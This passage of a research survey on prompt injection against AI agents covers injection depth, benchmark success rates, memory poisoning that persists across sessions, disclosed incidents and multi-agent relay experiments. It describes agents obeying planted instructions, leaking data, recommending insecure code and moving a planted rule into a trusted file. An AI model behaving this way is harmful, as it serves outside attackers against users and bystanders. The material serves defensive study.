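The phases form only a loose chain, because breaking one link does not always stop the attack. Reconnaissance and command and control are both optional in this model, and only command and control requires persistence. Blocking reconnaissance, persistence, or command and control would therefore leave many attacks intact. Brodt and colleagues present the model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and it works well for that purpose.

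But it can't locate a failure. In the two-agent pipeline, an analyst could correctly record initial access, persistence, lateral movement and a harmful email and still not know which component was at fault.

### Injections that the agent never reads

An attack can fail because the model resisted it or because the injected text never reached the model. Most success rates count both as failures. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured them separately by varying how late in a task the injected text appeared.

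Rashidi wrote 20 tasks, such as finding a financial report and summarising it, each with a planned sequence of three tools. In each run, the software added an injected instruction to the output of one tool, and the "depth" was that tool's place in the sequence. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and could take up to five turns. An attack succeeded if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared in the inputs of a tool that could act on it. The target never appeared there in runs without an injection.

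| Depth | Runs (of 20) in which the agent got that far | Runs in which it obeyed | Success rate | Rate among runs that got that far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(agent reads the text) × P(agent obeys, given that it reads the text).

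Between depths 1 and 2, the success rate fell by two-thirds, mostly because the agent was less likely to read the injected text. The chance that it read the text fell from 90 to 35 per cent, while the chance that it obeyed the text once it had read it fell only from 67 to 57 per cent. In one task, the user asked what meetings were scheduled that week. When the calendar tool returned the injected text, the agent sent the calendar data to the attacker. When the text was in the contact lookup, planned as the next step, the agent answered from the calendar and stopped before reading the text, so it was no more secure in that run.

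The zeros at depths 4 and 5 have a similar explanation. No task needed more than three tools, so the agent could reach a fourth or fifth result only by making extra calls. It did so in five runs and ignored the injection each time, but five runs are too few to show that late injections are harmless. Changing the turn limit to three or seven made almost no difference.

The last column of the table suggests that the agent also became harder to divert once it was well into a task. Rashidi's possible explanation is that earlier harmless results may have given the model a firmer sense of what it was doing. The evidence is thin, with only seven relevant runs at depth 2 and seven at depth 3. Changing the injection's depth also moved it to a different tool, so the text might have appeared in a calendar at depth 1 and in a list of contacts at depth 2. Rashidi also inferred whether the agent had read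 the text from the number of tool calls it made, which is only a rough guide because the agent called the third tool first in one run.

File tasks did not follow the general pattern. Injections succeeded in two of four runs at depth 1 and three of four at depth 2, because the agent usually had to search for a file and then open it before it could answer. Exposure depends on whether the task requires the agent to read the result containing the injection. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction in METAPI between necessary reads, which supply information for an action the task requires, and accidental ones. An agent that completes the task will almost certainly be exposed to text injected into a necessary read.

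Rashidi concludes that checking only the first tool result would cover 12 of the 18 successful attacks with much less work than checking every result. This holds for a set of short tasks with equal numbers of attacks at each depth. In a pipeline whose agents routinely read dozens of results, the first would probably account for a much smaller share of successful attacks.

The same tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, produced no successful attacks at any depth. At depth 1, Haiku answered without calling any tool in 9 of the 20 runs, so it could not have read the injected text. In the other 11, it called at least one tool and did not follow the injected instructions. The zero success rate therefore reflects both real resistance and a tendency not to use tools, which would be a defect in an agent that depends on them. Both models are well behind the current ones, so the percentages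 are mostly of historical interest, but any test that doesn't record whether the model read the attack has the same ambiguity.

### Success rates on current models

Laboratories now publish detailed prompt injection results, but they usually group them by the kind of work an agent does, not by entry channel. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, covers coding, tool use, computer use (operating a screen with mouse and keyboard) and browser use. A coding agent can read project rules, source files, issues and error messages, so a single rate for coding mixes several channels. The results are also for an older model, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced its successor on 9 November.

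| Test of Fable 5.1 | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, computer use | Chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds | 4.1% |
| Fixed attacks, coding | Same | 0.3% |
| Fixed attacks, tool use | Same | 0.0% |
| Trained attacker, coding | Share of all attempts that succeed | 9.26% |
| Trained attacker, coding, with injection detectors | Same | 2.05% |

The fixed attacks come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models. For this test, Anthropic switched off its specific protections against injection but kept its general safety classifiers, which sometimes redirect a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of the coding runs, so the coding figure reflects both models. Across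 the benchmark, attacks succeeded about equally often whichever model answered.

Across all three kinds of work, the attacker had a 1.0 per cent chance of succeeding within 15 attempts against Fable 5.1. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest of the other developers' models at 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may include further safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because attacks tailored to a model make it look weaker.

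The trained attacker is a tougher test. Gray Swan trained an automated system, Shade, on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged on newer ones, with 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios. It succeeded at least once against Fable 5.1 in 31 of the 40 scenarios, and in 18 when detectors inspected tool results before the model acted on them. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment, and that they risk being detected if they keep trying. That is fair, but an attacker can also send one email to many people. A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on the fixed benchmark, which would still mean roughly one success per thousand inboxes.

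The two tests rank models differently, so a buyer who saw only the fixed benchmark would choose the wrong model to withstand a determined attacker. On the fixed attacks, 1.0 per cent of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 4.8 per cent against Claude Opus 5. Against the trained attacker, without detectors, Opus 5 did better than Fable 5.1. In that test, 2.68 per cent of attempts succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3 per cent against the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

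Results for one model can also change between versions of a test. When Opus 5 came out in July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added, the figure for the same model was 4.8 per cent. The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios. Anthropic is more cautious about browsers in its September card, which notes that attacks developed against Opus 4.7 still work on more recent models when additional safeguards are off.

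Injection success rates varied much more between kinds of work earlier in 2026. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In computer use without safeguards, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. Computer use was still the most vulnerable of the three kinds of work for Fable 5.1 on the fixed benchmark, but attacks succeeded far less often.

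*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of direct injection attacks and 97.13 per cent of indirect ones. About 3 in 100 indirect attacks therefore succeeded, compared with 1 in 10,000 direct ones. These figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Sol is more or less robust than Fable 5.1.

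Wang and colleagues used METAPI to add injections to three existing benchmarks, which cover personal assistants, customer service and command-line work. They consider AgentDojo, the most popular injection benchmark, too narrow for current agents, with its 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated environments. They tested several defences with models from five families, including GPT and Claude, and found none that consistently kept agents both useful and secure. The attacker in their tests can change only text that an outsider could plausibly control, but may know which model and defence are in use.

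## How injected instructions persist across sessions

An injected instruction persists if it still influences a model's behavior after the step or session in which it arrived. Storage alone isn't enough, because a hostile email can sit in an archive for years without effect unless something brings it back into a model's context and it changes what the model does. In the two-agent example, the shared memory only stores the stranger's instruction until agent B reads it and acts on it.

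EchoLeak, the attack that reached Microsoft 365 Copilot through an employee's mailbox, involved storage but not persistence by this definition, although Brodt and colleagues count it as involving both. No model had read the email before the search retrieved it, so the email had no earlier influence that could persist, and the rest of the attack took place within one session.

An injected instruction can also influence later sessions after its original text is gone. An agent may save a paraphrase of a web page, or write a file that follows the page's instruction, so a later search for the attacker's exact words could find nothing.

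### The life cycle of a stored injection

Xie and colleagues divide a persistent attack into four steps. Adversarial content enters the system (injection). The system keeps that content, or something derived from it, after the session ends (persistence). The kept content enters the context of a later session (incorporation) and changes the model's output or actions in the attacker's favour (activation). In terms of the four attack phases, these steps are exposure, storage, a second exposure and execution. The name "persistence" is a little misleading, because at that step the system has only stored the content.

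They call the whole sequence cross-session stored prompt injection. It is independent of the split between direct and indirect injection, which gives four combinations.

| | Influence ends with the session | Influence outlives the session |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A customer gets a shop's chatbot to reveal its instructions | A user of a shared agent gets it to save a rule that affects the next user |
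| Indirect | A web page gets an assistant to forward a private email | A web page gets an assistant to save a false fact, which shapes an answer weeks later |

In the right-hand column, the harm can occur long after the attacker has left, and the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim will ask for or have access to the memory store. Xie and colleagues assume an attacker who can only supply content through the system's normal interfaces, so anything that enters the store does so through the agent's ordinary behaviour.

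The name comes from stored cross-site scripting, a flaw in web software. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver a malicious script to other people, whose browsers run it because it appears to come from the site. In the reflected kind, the script typically travels in a link, and the site sends it back to whoever clicks. In the stored kind, the site saves the script, perhaps in a comment, and delivers it to everyone who opens the page later. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) make the same comparison, likening ordinary indirect injection to reflected scripting and injection through memory to stored scripting.

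The comparison is right about the delay and the change of victim, but it works less well for what happens to the stored text. A website normally returns a saved script unchanged, and a vulnerable page runs it on every visit. An agent may save only a summary of what it read, may never retrieve that summary, and may ignore it if it does. The attack can fail at each of these points, and a single success rate doesn't show which.

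### Where stored attacks fail

Xie and colleagues' benchmark has 486 cases in online shopping, travel and finance, which they ran three times on each of five models. They recorded whether the agent wrote the adversarial content to its persistent state, whether that content came back into a context in the next session, and whether the attacker's goal then came about. The overall success rate is the product of three probabilities:

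P(success) = P(written) × P(incorporated, given written) × P(activated, given incorporated).

The online shopping results for two of the models show why the breakdown matters.

| Model | Written | Incorporated, if written | Activated, if incorporated | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 37.0% | 93.3% | 100% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 74.4% | 39.6% | 28.4% |

Multiplying the rates at which a model writes the injected content, encounters it again and then acts on it gives 0.370 × 0.933 × 1.000 = 0.345 for GLM-5.1, which matches the published 34.6 per cent apart from the effect of averaging over three runs. For Llama-3.1-8B, the result is 0.963 × 0.744 × 0.396 = 0.284. In 1,000 attempts, GLM would write the content 370 times, encounter it again about 345 times and act on it all 345 times. Llama would write it 963 times, encounter it again about 716 times and act on it 284 times.

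The totals are only about six points apart, but the models fail at different stages. GLM usually doesn't store the injected content, but it acts on whatever it does store. Llama stores nearly everything and later acts on little of it, so its memory fills up with hostile text that has not yet done any harm. Some of that text could take effect if the developer later switched the same agent to a model that follows stored instructions more often.

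GLM's 100 per cent covers only content that GLM itself wrote to memory. In the shopping cases, attacks on it succeeded 81.5 per cent of the time when they tried to plant a false fact, 22.2 per cent when they tried to redirect an action, and never when they tried to change a preference. Most of what it stored and acted on was therefore false information. The content it did not store may be content it would also not have acted on later, so the 100 per cent may not hold for content that reaches its memory by another route.

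Across all models and settings, planted facts succeeded most often (73.6 per cent on average), followed by actions (35.5 per cent) and preferences (6.8 per cent). Xie and colleagues explain this order by how much authority each goal requires. An agent can accept a false price as information, but a planted preference has to displace the criteria the agent already uses to choose. Their headline average of 41.9 per cent combines all three goals, including false facts, which aren't instructions in the ordinary sense. The 35.5 per cent figure for actions is therefore more relevant to stored instructions that redirect what an agent does.

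The reasons for failure also differed from step to step. When the agent didn't write the content, it had explicitly refused in 71.3 per cent of cases. When stored content didn't come back, the agent had usually (79.4 per cent) never searched its memory. It escaped in those cases more by luck than by resistance, as Rashidi's agent did when it answered before reaching the injected tool result, and the next task may well prompt a search. Stored content came back every time when the software loaded it automatically, but only about half the time when the agent had to search for it. A developer who moves a memory from a searchable store into a file that loads at the start of every session therefore makes any hostile text in it much more likely to work.

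*MemSecBench* (2026) followed attacks through a similar series of steps in 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. On average, 84.2 per cent of attacks passed the writing stage, 76.1 per cent remained after recall, 53.7 per cent influenced the agent's decisions and 50.3 per cent caused the intended harm. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to use the recalled memory. Xie and colleagues also found that activation was the weakest step on average, at 64.6 per cent. Current memory systems seem to filter out little themselves, which leaves most of the filtering to the model.

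The write rates are the least certain part of this evidence. Xie and colleagues began each run with an adversarial request to the agent, so the first column of the table measures how often an agent saves something when the person addressing it asks, which is what memory is for. Getting the same result through a stranger's web page is probably harder. Gadgil and colleagues tried early on to make Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, rewrite their own memory files using outside content. They could not do so reliably, so they studied what happens once hostile text is already in the files.

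The benchmark also included four open-source detectors, none newer than 2025. They flagged between 0 and 14.8 per cent of the attacks in the first session, and between 0.4 and 36.2 per cent when the stored content reappeared in the second. Detectors trained on openly hostile prompts are poorly suited to catching instructions that look like ordinary saved facts. With so few attacks flagged in the first session, most of the content would reach the store unmarked.

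### After the source is gone

MemHarmBench, by Wang and colleagues, tests whether an instruction still affects an agent after its source is removed. In the example of the redirected reimbursement, the agent saves the imported note's instruction in its memory. The researchers then remove the note, start a new session and ask for a routine expense summary without mentioning the false recipient or the instruction. If the summary still names the false recipient, the influence must have come through something the agent kept.

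Two agents, Claude Code and the open-source OpenClaw, each ran the benchmark's 288 cases three times with each of two models from 2025. The 192 indirect cases therefore gave 576 attempts for each combination of agent and model.

| Agent and model | Rule retained | Decision redirected | Share of retained | Share of all 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 480 | 360 | 75.0% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 432 | 330 | 76.4% | 57.3% |
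| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 528 | 330 | 62.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 480 | 285 | 59.4% | 49.5% |

Wang and colleagues report the figures in the fourth column, which cover only runs in which the agent had kept the rule. In those runs, the rule redirected between 59 and 76 per cent of decisions. By that measure OpenClaw with Gemini looks clearly worse than Claude Code with GPT-5, but 330 attacks succeeded against each, because OpenClaw with Gemini kept fewer rules and followed a larger share of those it kept. The last column is the better guide to overall exposure, although it may be slightly too low because it counts every run without a retained rule as a failed attack.

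In 55.7 per cent of eligible episodes, averaged over the four combinations, the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no visible anomaly such as looping or contradicting itself. The user of such an expense summary would receive a complete document with one wrong name in it. Monitoring that looks for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss the error.

The retention figures overstate the attacker's success, as do the write rates in Xie and colleagues' benchmark. The first task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and if a check finds no saved rule, the agent gets one more prompt in the same session. A smaller, stricter test exposed Claude Code, running the newer Claude Haiku 5.5, just once to a hostile image on a mock shopping page and carried over only the agent's own memory. The agent retained the rule in 52.5 per cent of runs and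 made the attacker's choice in 40.0 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent when the image was harmless. That rate was 42.5 per cent when the same hostile content appeared as text. Persistence therefore doesn't depend entirely on a set-up that favours the attacker, though this test covered only one model on pages built for the purpose.

Retained rules faded slowly. Wang and colleagues put zero, two or four unrelated work sessions between the exposure and the test. After four sessions, the share of redirected decisions among runs that had initially retained the rule fell from 70 to 60 per cent with GPT-5 and from 62.5 to 50 per cent with Gemini. With each model, nine decisions that the rule had redirected at first were correct after four sessions, but three that had been correct became wrong. A single clean test some days after an incident is therefore weak evidence that the rule is gone.

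The victim may also be someone who never used the agent. MemHarmBench separates harm to users, to owners of a project or workspace, and to outsiders, such as a person whose review record the agent fills in with the wrong score. With OpenClaw, retained rules redirected 79.6 per cent of decisions that affected outsiders and 79.0 per cent of those that affected users. With Claude Code, the rate was 64.2 per cent for both groups. An outsider has no access to the agent's memory and may not know an agent was involved.

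The tests involved decisions in invented business records, with no real payments. GPT-5 graded the results, including its own. In the main tests, Claude Code carried over more than its memory between sessions, so the memory may not have been the only cause of a redirected decision.

### How stored text gains authority

A model should be wary of a web page because it arrives in the context as a tool result, but a rule in the agent's own memory looks as if the user approved it. To test how agents respond to such a rule, Gadgil and colleagues planted one in the workspace of a fictional software engineer and then assigned ordinary work. One rule would have made new code expose a secret key, one called for an outdated software package with known flaws, and one promoted a credit card. Each agent did a task that could trigger the rule, then an unrelated task, then a second task that could trigger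 it. The researchers ran each combination of model and rule ten times.

Across all three rules, the attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in 26.7 per cent of tasks, but the planted text survived in 96.7 per cent of runs. Every success involved the software package, and Opus never followed the key or credit card rules. When it noticed the credit card rule, it warned the user that the rule was probably an injection and offered to delete it. That is reasonable for an assistant that shouldn't edit its user's files without asking. But if the user overlooks the warning, the rule will still be there when a weaker model later opens the same workspace.

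GPT-5.2 treated the injected instruction to install the software package as legitimate, even though the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of zero. The model didn't run the installation itself but told the user to do it. It also moved the instruction from a file of coding preferences to the most trusted file in the workspace, which loads at the start of every session.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the key rule in 60 per cent of first tasks and 100 per cent of second ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to precedent, because the first task left a file containing the harmful code, and seeing that code made the agent less suspicious. That can't be the whole explanation, since in four of the ten runs the first task left no such code and the agent still followed the rule in the second. With ten runs, some of the difference may be chance. Where the first task did leave the code,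 the injection had spread from the memory into the user's project, so deleting the rule would not remove the code.

Some agents removed planted rules. GPT-5.2 deleted the key rule in all ten runs and GPT-5.5 in eight, and both replaced it with a security rule of their own. However, no model reliably removed every planted rule, and the same model could remove one and promote another.

### Disclosed incidents

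The best-known early case is SpAIware, which the security blog Embrace The Red described in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* in September 2024. The researcher behind the blog had told OpenAI in May that a web page could plant false memories in ChatGPT, but OpenAI closed the report as a matter of model safety, not security. In June the researcher sent a full demonstration, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app leak both sides of every later conversation. OpenAI fixed the app in September by closing the route through which the data left, but a web page could still write to the memory.

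In 2026, researchers at Cisco disclosed a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code across every project on a user's machine. The attack started with a malicious software package, which ran as ordinary code once the user had approved its installation and then overwrote the agent's memory files. Only the later steps were prompt injection, since the package could plant the text without a model reading or obeying it. The version that Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of each memory file into the system prompt, where the model treated them as part of its basic instructions. When the researchers asked the compromised agent where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service, it recommended putting the key directly in the project's source code and gave no warning. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026),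 Cisco's Idan Habler discusses how one poisoned memory can also reach other users and sub-agents.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it treats the user's account as fully trusted, so programs running under that account may change settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking what they install. There is a good case for this position, because malicious code with a user's permissions can do much worse than edit a memory file. But someone who removes the package could reasonably think the incident is over while the agent keeps giving bad advice. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, a member of the Cisco team calls the change the right fix for the attack path the team found, and asks how many other agents still trust their summaries and local files by default.

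OpenAI blocked one harmful result, and Anthropic reduced the authority of what the memory contains, but neither company stopped hostile text from getting into the memory. Both changes act late in the life cycle, probably because people want an assistant to remember what it learned from a document, and a memory that outside content could never influence would be much less useful.

Researchers staged both of those attacks, but Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting something similar for profit. Over 60 days, its security team identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies that tried to make AI assistants remember the company as a trusted or preferred source. The companies had put the prompts behind website buttons that offered to summarise a page. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the assistant received it as a message from the user.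 All 31 companies were real businesses, including one that sold security products. Ready-made tools for adding such buttons were freely available.

Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and found that their effect varied between assistants and over time. Several previously reported behaviours no longer worked in its own Copilot. Laboratory results vary too. Planted preferences succeeded only 6.8 per cent of the time in Xie and colleagues' tests, but in the credit card test GPT-5.5 recommended the planted card in all ten first tasks and nine of ten second ones. This may be because Xie and colleagues' agents had to choose between options by set criteria, which a preference would have to override. The user in the credit card test asked for general advice about spending, where it was easy to add one more recommendation. Most commercial attempts would target requests for general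 advice.

### Why clean-up is difficult

A stored injection is easy to remove when the hostile entry is already known. In *MemPoison* (2026), researchers deleted the one entry they knew was hostile and reran the task. More than 90 per cent of the responses that the entry had corrupted came out clean. This suggests that the model keeps no trace of the attack, which is expected because only the text in its context changed. After a real attack, someone first has to find the entry, and there may be several.

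An agent can spread hostile content from its memory when it condenses old entries into summaries, builds search indexes or passes notes to other agents. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these copies allow contamination to reappear after a clean-up that seemed successful. Plans and cached results that the agent made while the hostile entry was active can also survive the entry's deletion. For the company with two agents, deleting the summary from the shared memory would not affect a report that B had already filed, or a later summary that A had based on the first.

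*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes an example in which an agent had to say which label appears on a page of office software. Three memories held the same wrong conclusion, one as a raw observation, one as a fact derived from it and one as a short answer. After one repair method deleted all three, the agent still gave the wrong answer, presumably because the error survived in earlier steps of its work. Wiping the whole memory led to a different wrong answer, because the agent lost information it needed. The method that worked deleted the three entries, kept the harmless ones and reran the affected steps. The researchers chose this single case to illustrate their own method, but it shows how deletion can fail even when it removes every bad entry.

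Clean-up can also damage harmless memories. In *MemSecBench*, the repair removed the hostile content in 86.3 per cent of successfully poisoned cases, but passed the test of preserving harmless memories in only 62.5 per cent, and succeeded at both in about 56 per cent. The more common failure was to remove the hostile content but damage harmless memories, which a check for the attacker's text alone would record as a success.

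*memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for agents' memory operations, scores recovery in a way that penalises both errors:

recovery = H(E, U) × R.

E measures how much of the hostile content the clean-up removes, U how much useful memory it keeps, and R how well the memory resists the content's return. H is the harmonic mean, which is zero whenever either of its inputs is zero. Doing nothing therefore scores zero because E is zero, and so does wiping the store, because U is zero. In a test with 30 hostile entries, a set of detectors scored just 0.036. They search for typical signs of injection and for leaked secrets, and a plausible false statement has neither. The methods that helped most were recording where each entry came from (provenance) and rolling the memory back to an earlier state.

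Records of each memory's origin and backup copies of the memory both have to exist before the attack. Nobody can reliably add a record of origin to a memory that was saved without one, and a rollback needs a copy from before the contamination began, which may have been weeks before anyone noticed. Rolling back that far also discards everything legitimate the agent has learned since.

The hardest entries in that test combined a hostile instruction with a true and useful fact from a trusted source. No automatic method removed any of them without destroying useful memories, because the instruction and the fact were in the same entry. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a method for making agents selectively forget poisoned memories, lists this mixing as one of its main obstacles. Ordinary summarising could produce such entries with no extra effort by the attacker, for example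 when agent A condenses a page of accurate prices and one planted instruction into a single paragraph. The recovery tool in *memorywire* sets mixed entries aside for a person to review.

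## What stage-by-stage measurement shows as text passes between agents

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, October 2024), an early demonstration of relay between agents, tested chains in which only the first agent read outside documents. A hostile document could still take over later agents, because each compromised agent repeated the injected text in its message to the next. The attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often when agents saw only part of the earlier messages than when they shared the full history. When the attack failed, GPT-4o had mostly ignored the text, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, had more often garbled it or done nothing. Once GPT-4o had accepted the text, however, it carried out the attack more reliably than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

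Researchers have to check for the injected text at every handover between agents to find out which agent stopped it and whether the attack failed because of resistance or incompetence.

### Following a token through the pipeline

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) tested a pipeline like the two-agent example, with a document in place of the web page. The injected text contained a canary token, a unique harmless string that software can search for. Wang looked for the token in the text A received (exposure), what A wrote to memory (storage), what B read back (relay) and B's request to the reporting tool (execution).

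The experiments covered 950 runs on five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Newer models have since replaced all five. The first 764 runs used plain text, and a later version of the paper added 186 that started from a PDF file. The table shows the PDF runs in which the same model was used for both agents and no defence was active.

| Model | Injected text | Exposure | Storage | Relay | Execution |
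|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Visible | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | Invisible to a human reader | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Visible | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Invisible to a human reader | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku | Both kinds | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Sonnet | Visible | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
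| GPT-5-mini | Both kinds | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

A drop from one column to the next shows where the token stopped. The Claude models received it every time but never wrote it to memory, so it never reached agent B. With GPT-4o-mini, the token reached B's context in all six runs but B's report in only one, so the drop came when B decided what to do. GPT-5-mini never opened the PDF, so its zeros aren't evidence of resistance. Wang's conclusion that every model is fully exposed therefore holds for the text runs but not for the PDF runs.

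The relay column always matches the storage column, probably because B's task required it to read the memory. Xie and colleagues found that the two can differ a lot when an agent has to search for stored content.

Drops at the same stage can have different causes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of poisoned memories, sorts the replies of agents that saved nothing. Some agents refused the injected request, some ignored it, and others accepted it and repeated the attacker's goal as if it were a fact about the user, but happened not to store it. A token count would show the same drop at storage for all three groups.

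Text that survives filtering can also become more prominent afterwards. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) discusses agents that search the web and write long reports. These agents cite hostile pages less often than they retrieve them. They filter out some of this material when they combine their sources, but a claim that gets through may appear several times in the report, with a citation each time.

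### Filtering when writing and when reading

The text runs gave the same result for Claude on a larger sample. In 40 relay runs, neither Claude model wrote the token to the shared memory, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent. Across all the text scenarios, none of the 164 attacks on the Claude models succeeded, compared with 53 per cent of those on GPT-4o-mini.

Wang then paired different models in the two roles, again starting from a PDF with visible injected text.

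| Agent A, which writes | Agent B, which reads and acts | Token stored | Token in B's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Claude Haiku kept the token out of memory when it was the writer, but when it inherited memory written by GPT-4o-mini, it acted on the injected text in two of three runs. With only three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is 21 to 94 per cent, so Haiku might obey inherited text one time in five or nearly every time. Wang therefore treats the result as a hypothesis for a larger study. Some difference between the two roles is likely, since even 21 per cent is well above the highest rate consistent with the relay runs, 9 per cent, but its size is unknown.

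Wang's interpretation is that the model treats a document as untrusted but shared memory as a message from a trusted colleague. However, Agent A's job was to summarise, and a good summary leaves out irrelevant sentences, so Haiku may have dropped the token for brevity rather than safety. In that case, a task that called for full notes would give less protection. Wang did not separate the effects of the model's training, its system prompt and the design of the memory tool.

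The wording of the memory entry may matter as well. GPT-4o-mini acted on visible text in none of three runs when it had written the entry itself, but in all three when DeepSeek had written it. Wang suggests that DeepSeek copied the instruction word for word, while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something less like an order. The token survived in both cases, so tracking it doesn't reveal this change. The evidence is again weak, because if the writer made no difference, three successes among six runs would all fall on DeepSeek's side one time in 20.

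Based on these results, Wang recommends passing everything that agents write to a shared memory through a model that has proved to filter well, so that one filter at the point of writing protects every later reader. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which measures how much memory defences impair ordinary use, calls this a write-time defence. It distinguishes this from read-time defences, which act on the results of a memory search, and act-time defences, which check a memory just before it affects a decision.

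*MemPoison* describes a weakness in filtering memory entries only when they are written. A write-time filter can check the new entry against its source and the existing memory, but not against what a later user will ask or which other entries a search will retrieve with it. It therefore has to let through an entry that looks harmless alone. To address this, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) adds a second check at retrieval, which compares each entry with the current task and normally blocks instructions from untrusted sources. In Wang's mixed pairs, such a check would have been applied to GPT-4o-mini's note before Haiku read it.

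A model can also add instructions when it writes a summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) studies the summaries that an agent writes for itself when a long task outgrows its context. Such a summary can contain a rule that nobody gave, which the agent later reads as part of its own memory. The model writing the summary could therefore remove a stranger's instruction and add one of its own. An investigator who later found that rule in the memory could search for an attacker when the model itself had written the rule.

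### Problems with the counts

Wang's paper describes all 764 text runs as attacked, but 256 of them were clean controls. The text reports 428 attacked runs without a defence, while one of the results tables adds up to 412. The text also reports 22 compromised runs, where the table has 49. The table is probably closer to the truth, because GPT-4o-mini's rate of 53 per cent, with its published interval of 41 to 65, implies about 30 or more compromised runs for that model alone.

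The last discrepancy matters because Wang inspected the 22 runs by hand to confirm that the agent had obeyed the injected text rather than just quoted it. If 49 runs were compromised, more than half of them may not have been checked this way.

One of the four text scenarios succeeded in only 2 of 132 runs across all models. Wang attributes this to how the injected text was written, not to the models' resistance. If the 164 Claude runs were spread evenly across the scenarios, about 40 of them used an attack that almost no model would have followed. This doesn't undermine the finding that Claude kept the token out of memory, because that finding comes from the relay runs, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

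### Different results on different channels

DeepSeek's results depended almost entirely on how the injected text arrived. It followed none of the 24 injections that came through memory and all 8 that came through a stream of tool results. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95 per cent confidence intervals are far apart, at roughly 0 to 14 per cent and 68 to 100 per cent.

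DeepSeek did not resist injections through memory in every test. In the PDF runs, the injected text also passed through a shared memory on its way to agent B, and DeepSeek acted on it in all six runs. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, with 12 of 12 attacks through memory succeeding in the text runs and only 1 of 6 in the PDF runs. The ranking of the two models reversed between the tests, so a buyer would need both to compare them.

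Defences had the same limitation. Wang tested three simple ones and a combination of them, and each failed when the text arrived by a channel it did not monitor. The attacker did not need to know about the defence. One detector missed the PDF text because it was designed to inspect a different part of the traffic. A filter on memory writes failed in some of the text runs but stopped every attack in the PDF runs, where the text had to pass through it. Wang's first summary, which gave attacks a 100 per cent success rate under every defence, was therefore too sweeping.

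Paul and Nandy (2026) found similar results in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* when they attacked a larger system, which used six agents to analyse financial documents. They tested it with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and recorded the highest success rate among the three models.

| Defence | User input | Tool results | Messages between agents | Attacks on the coordinating agent |
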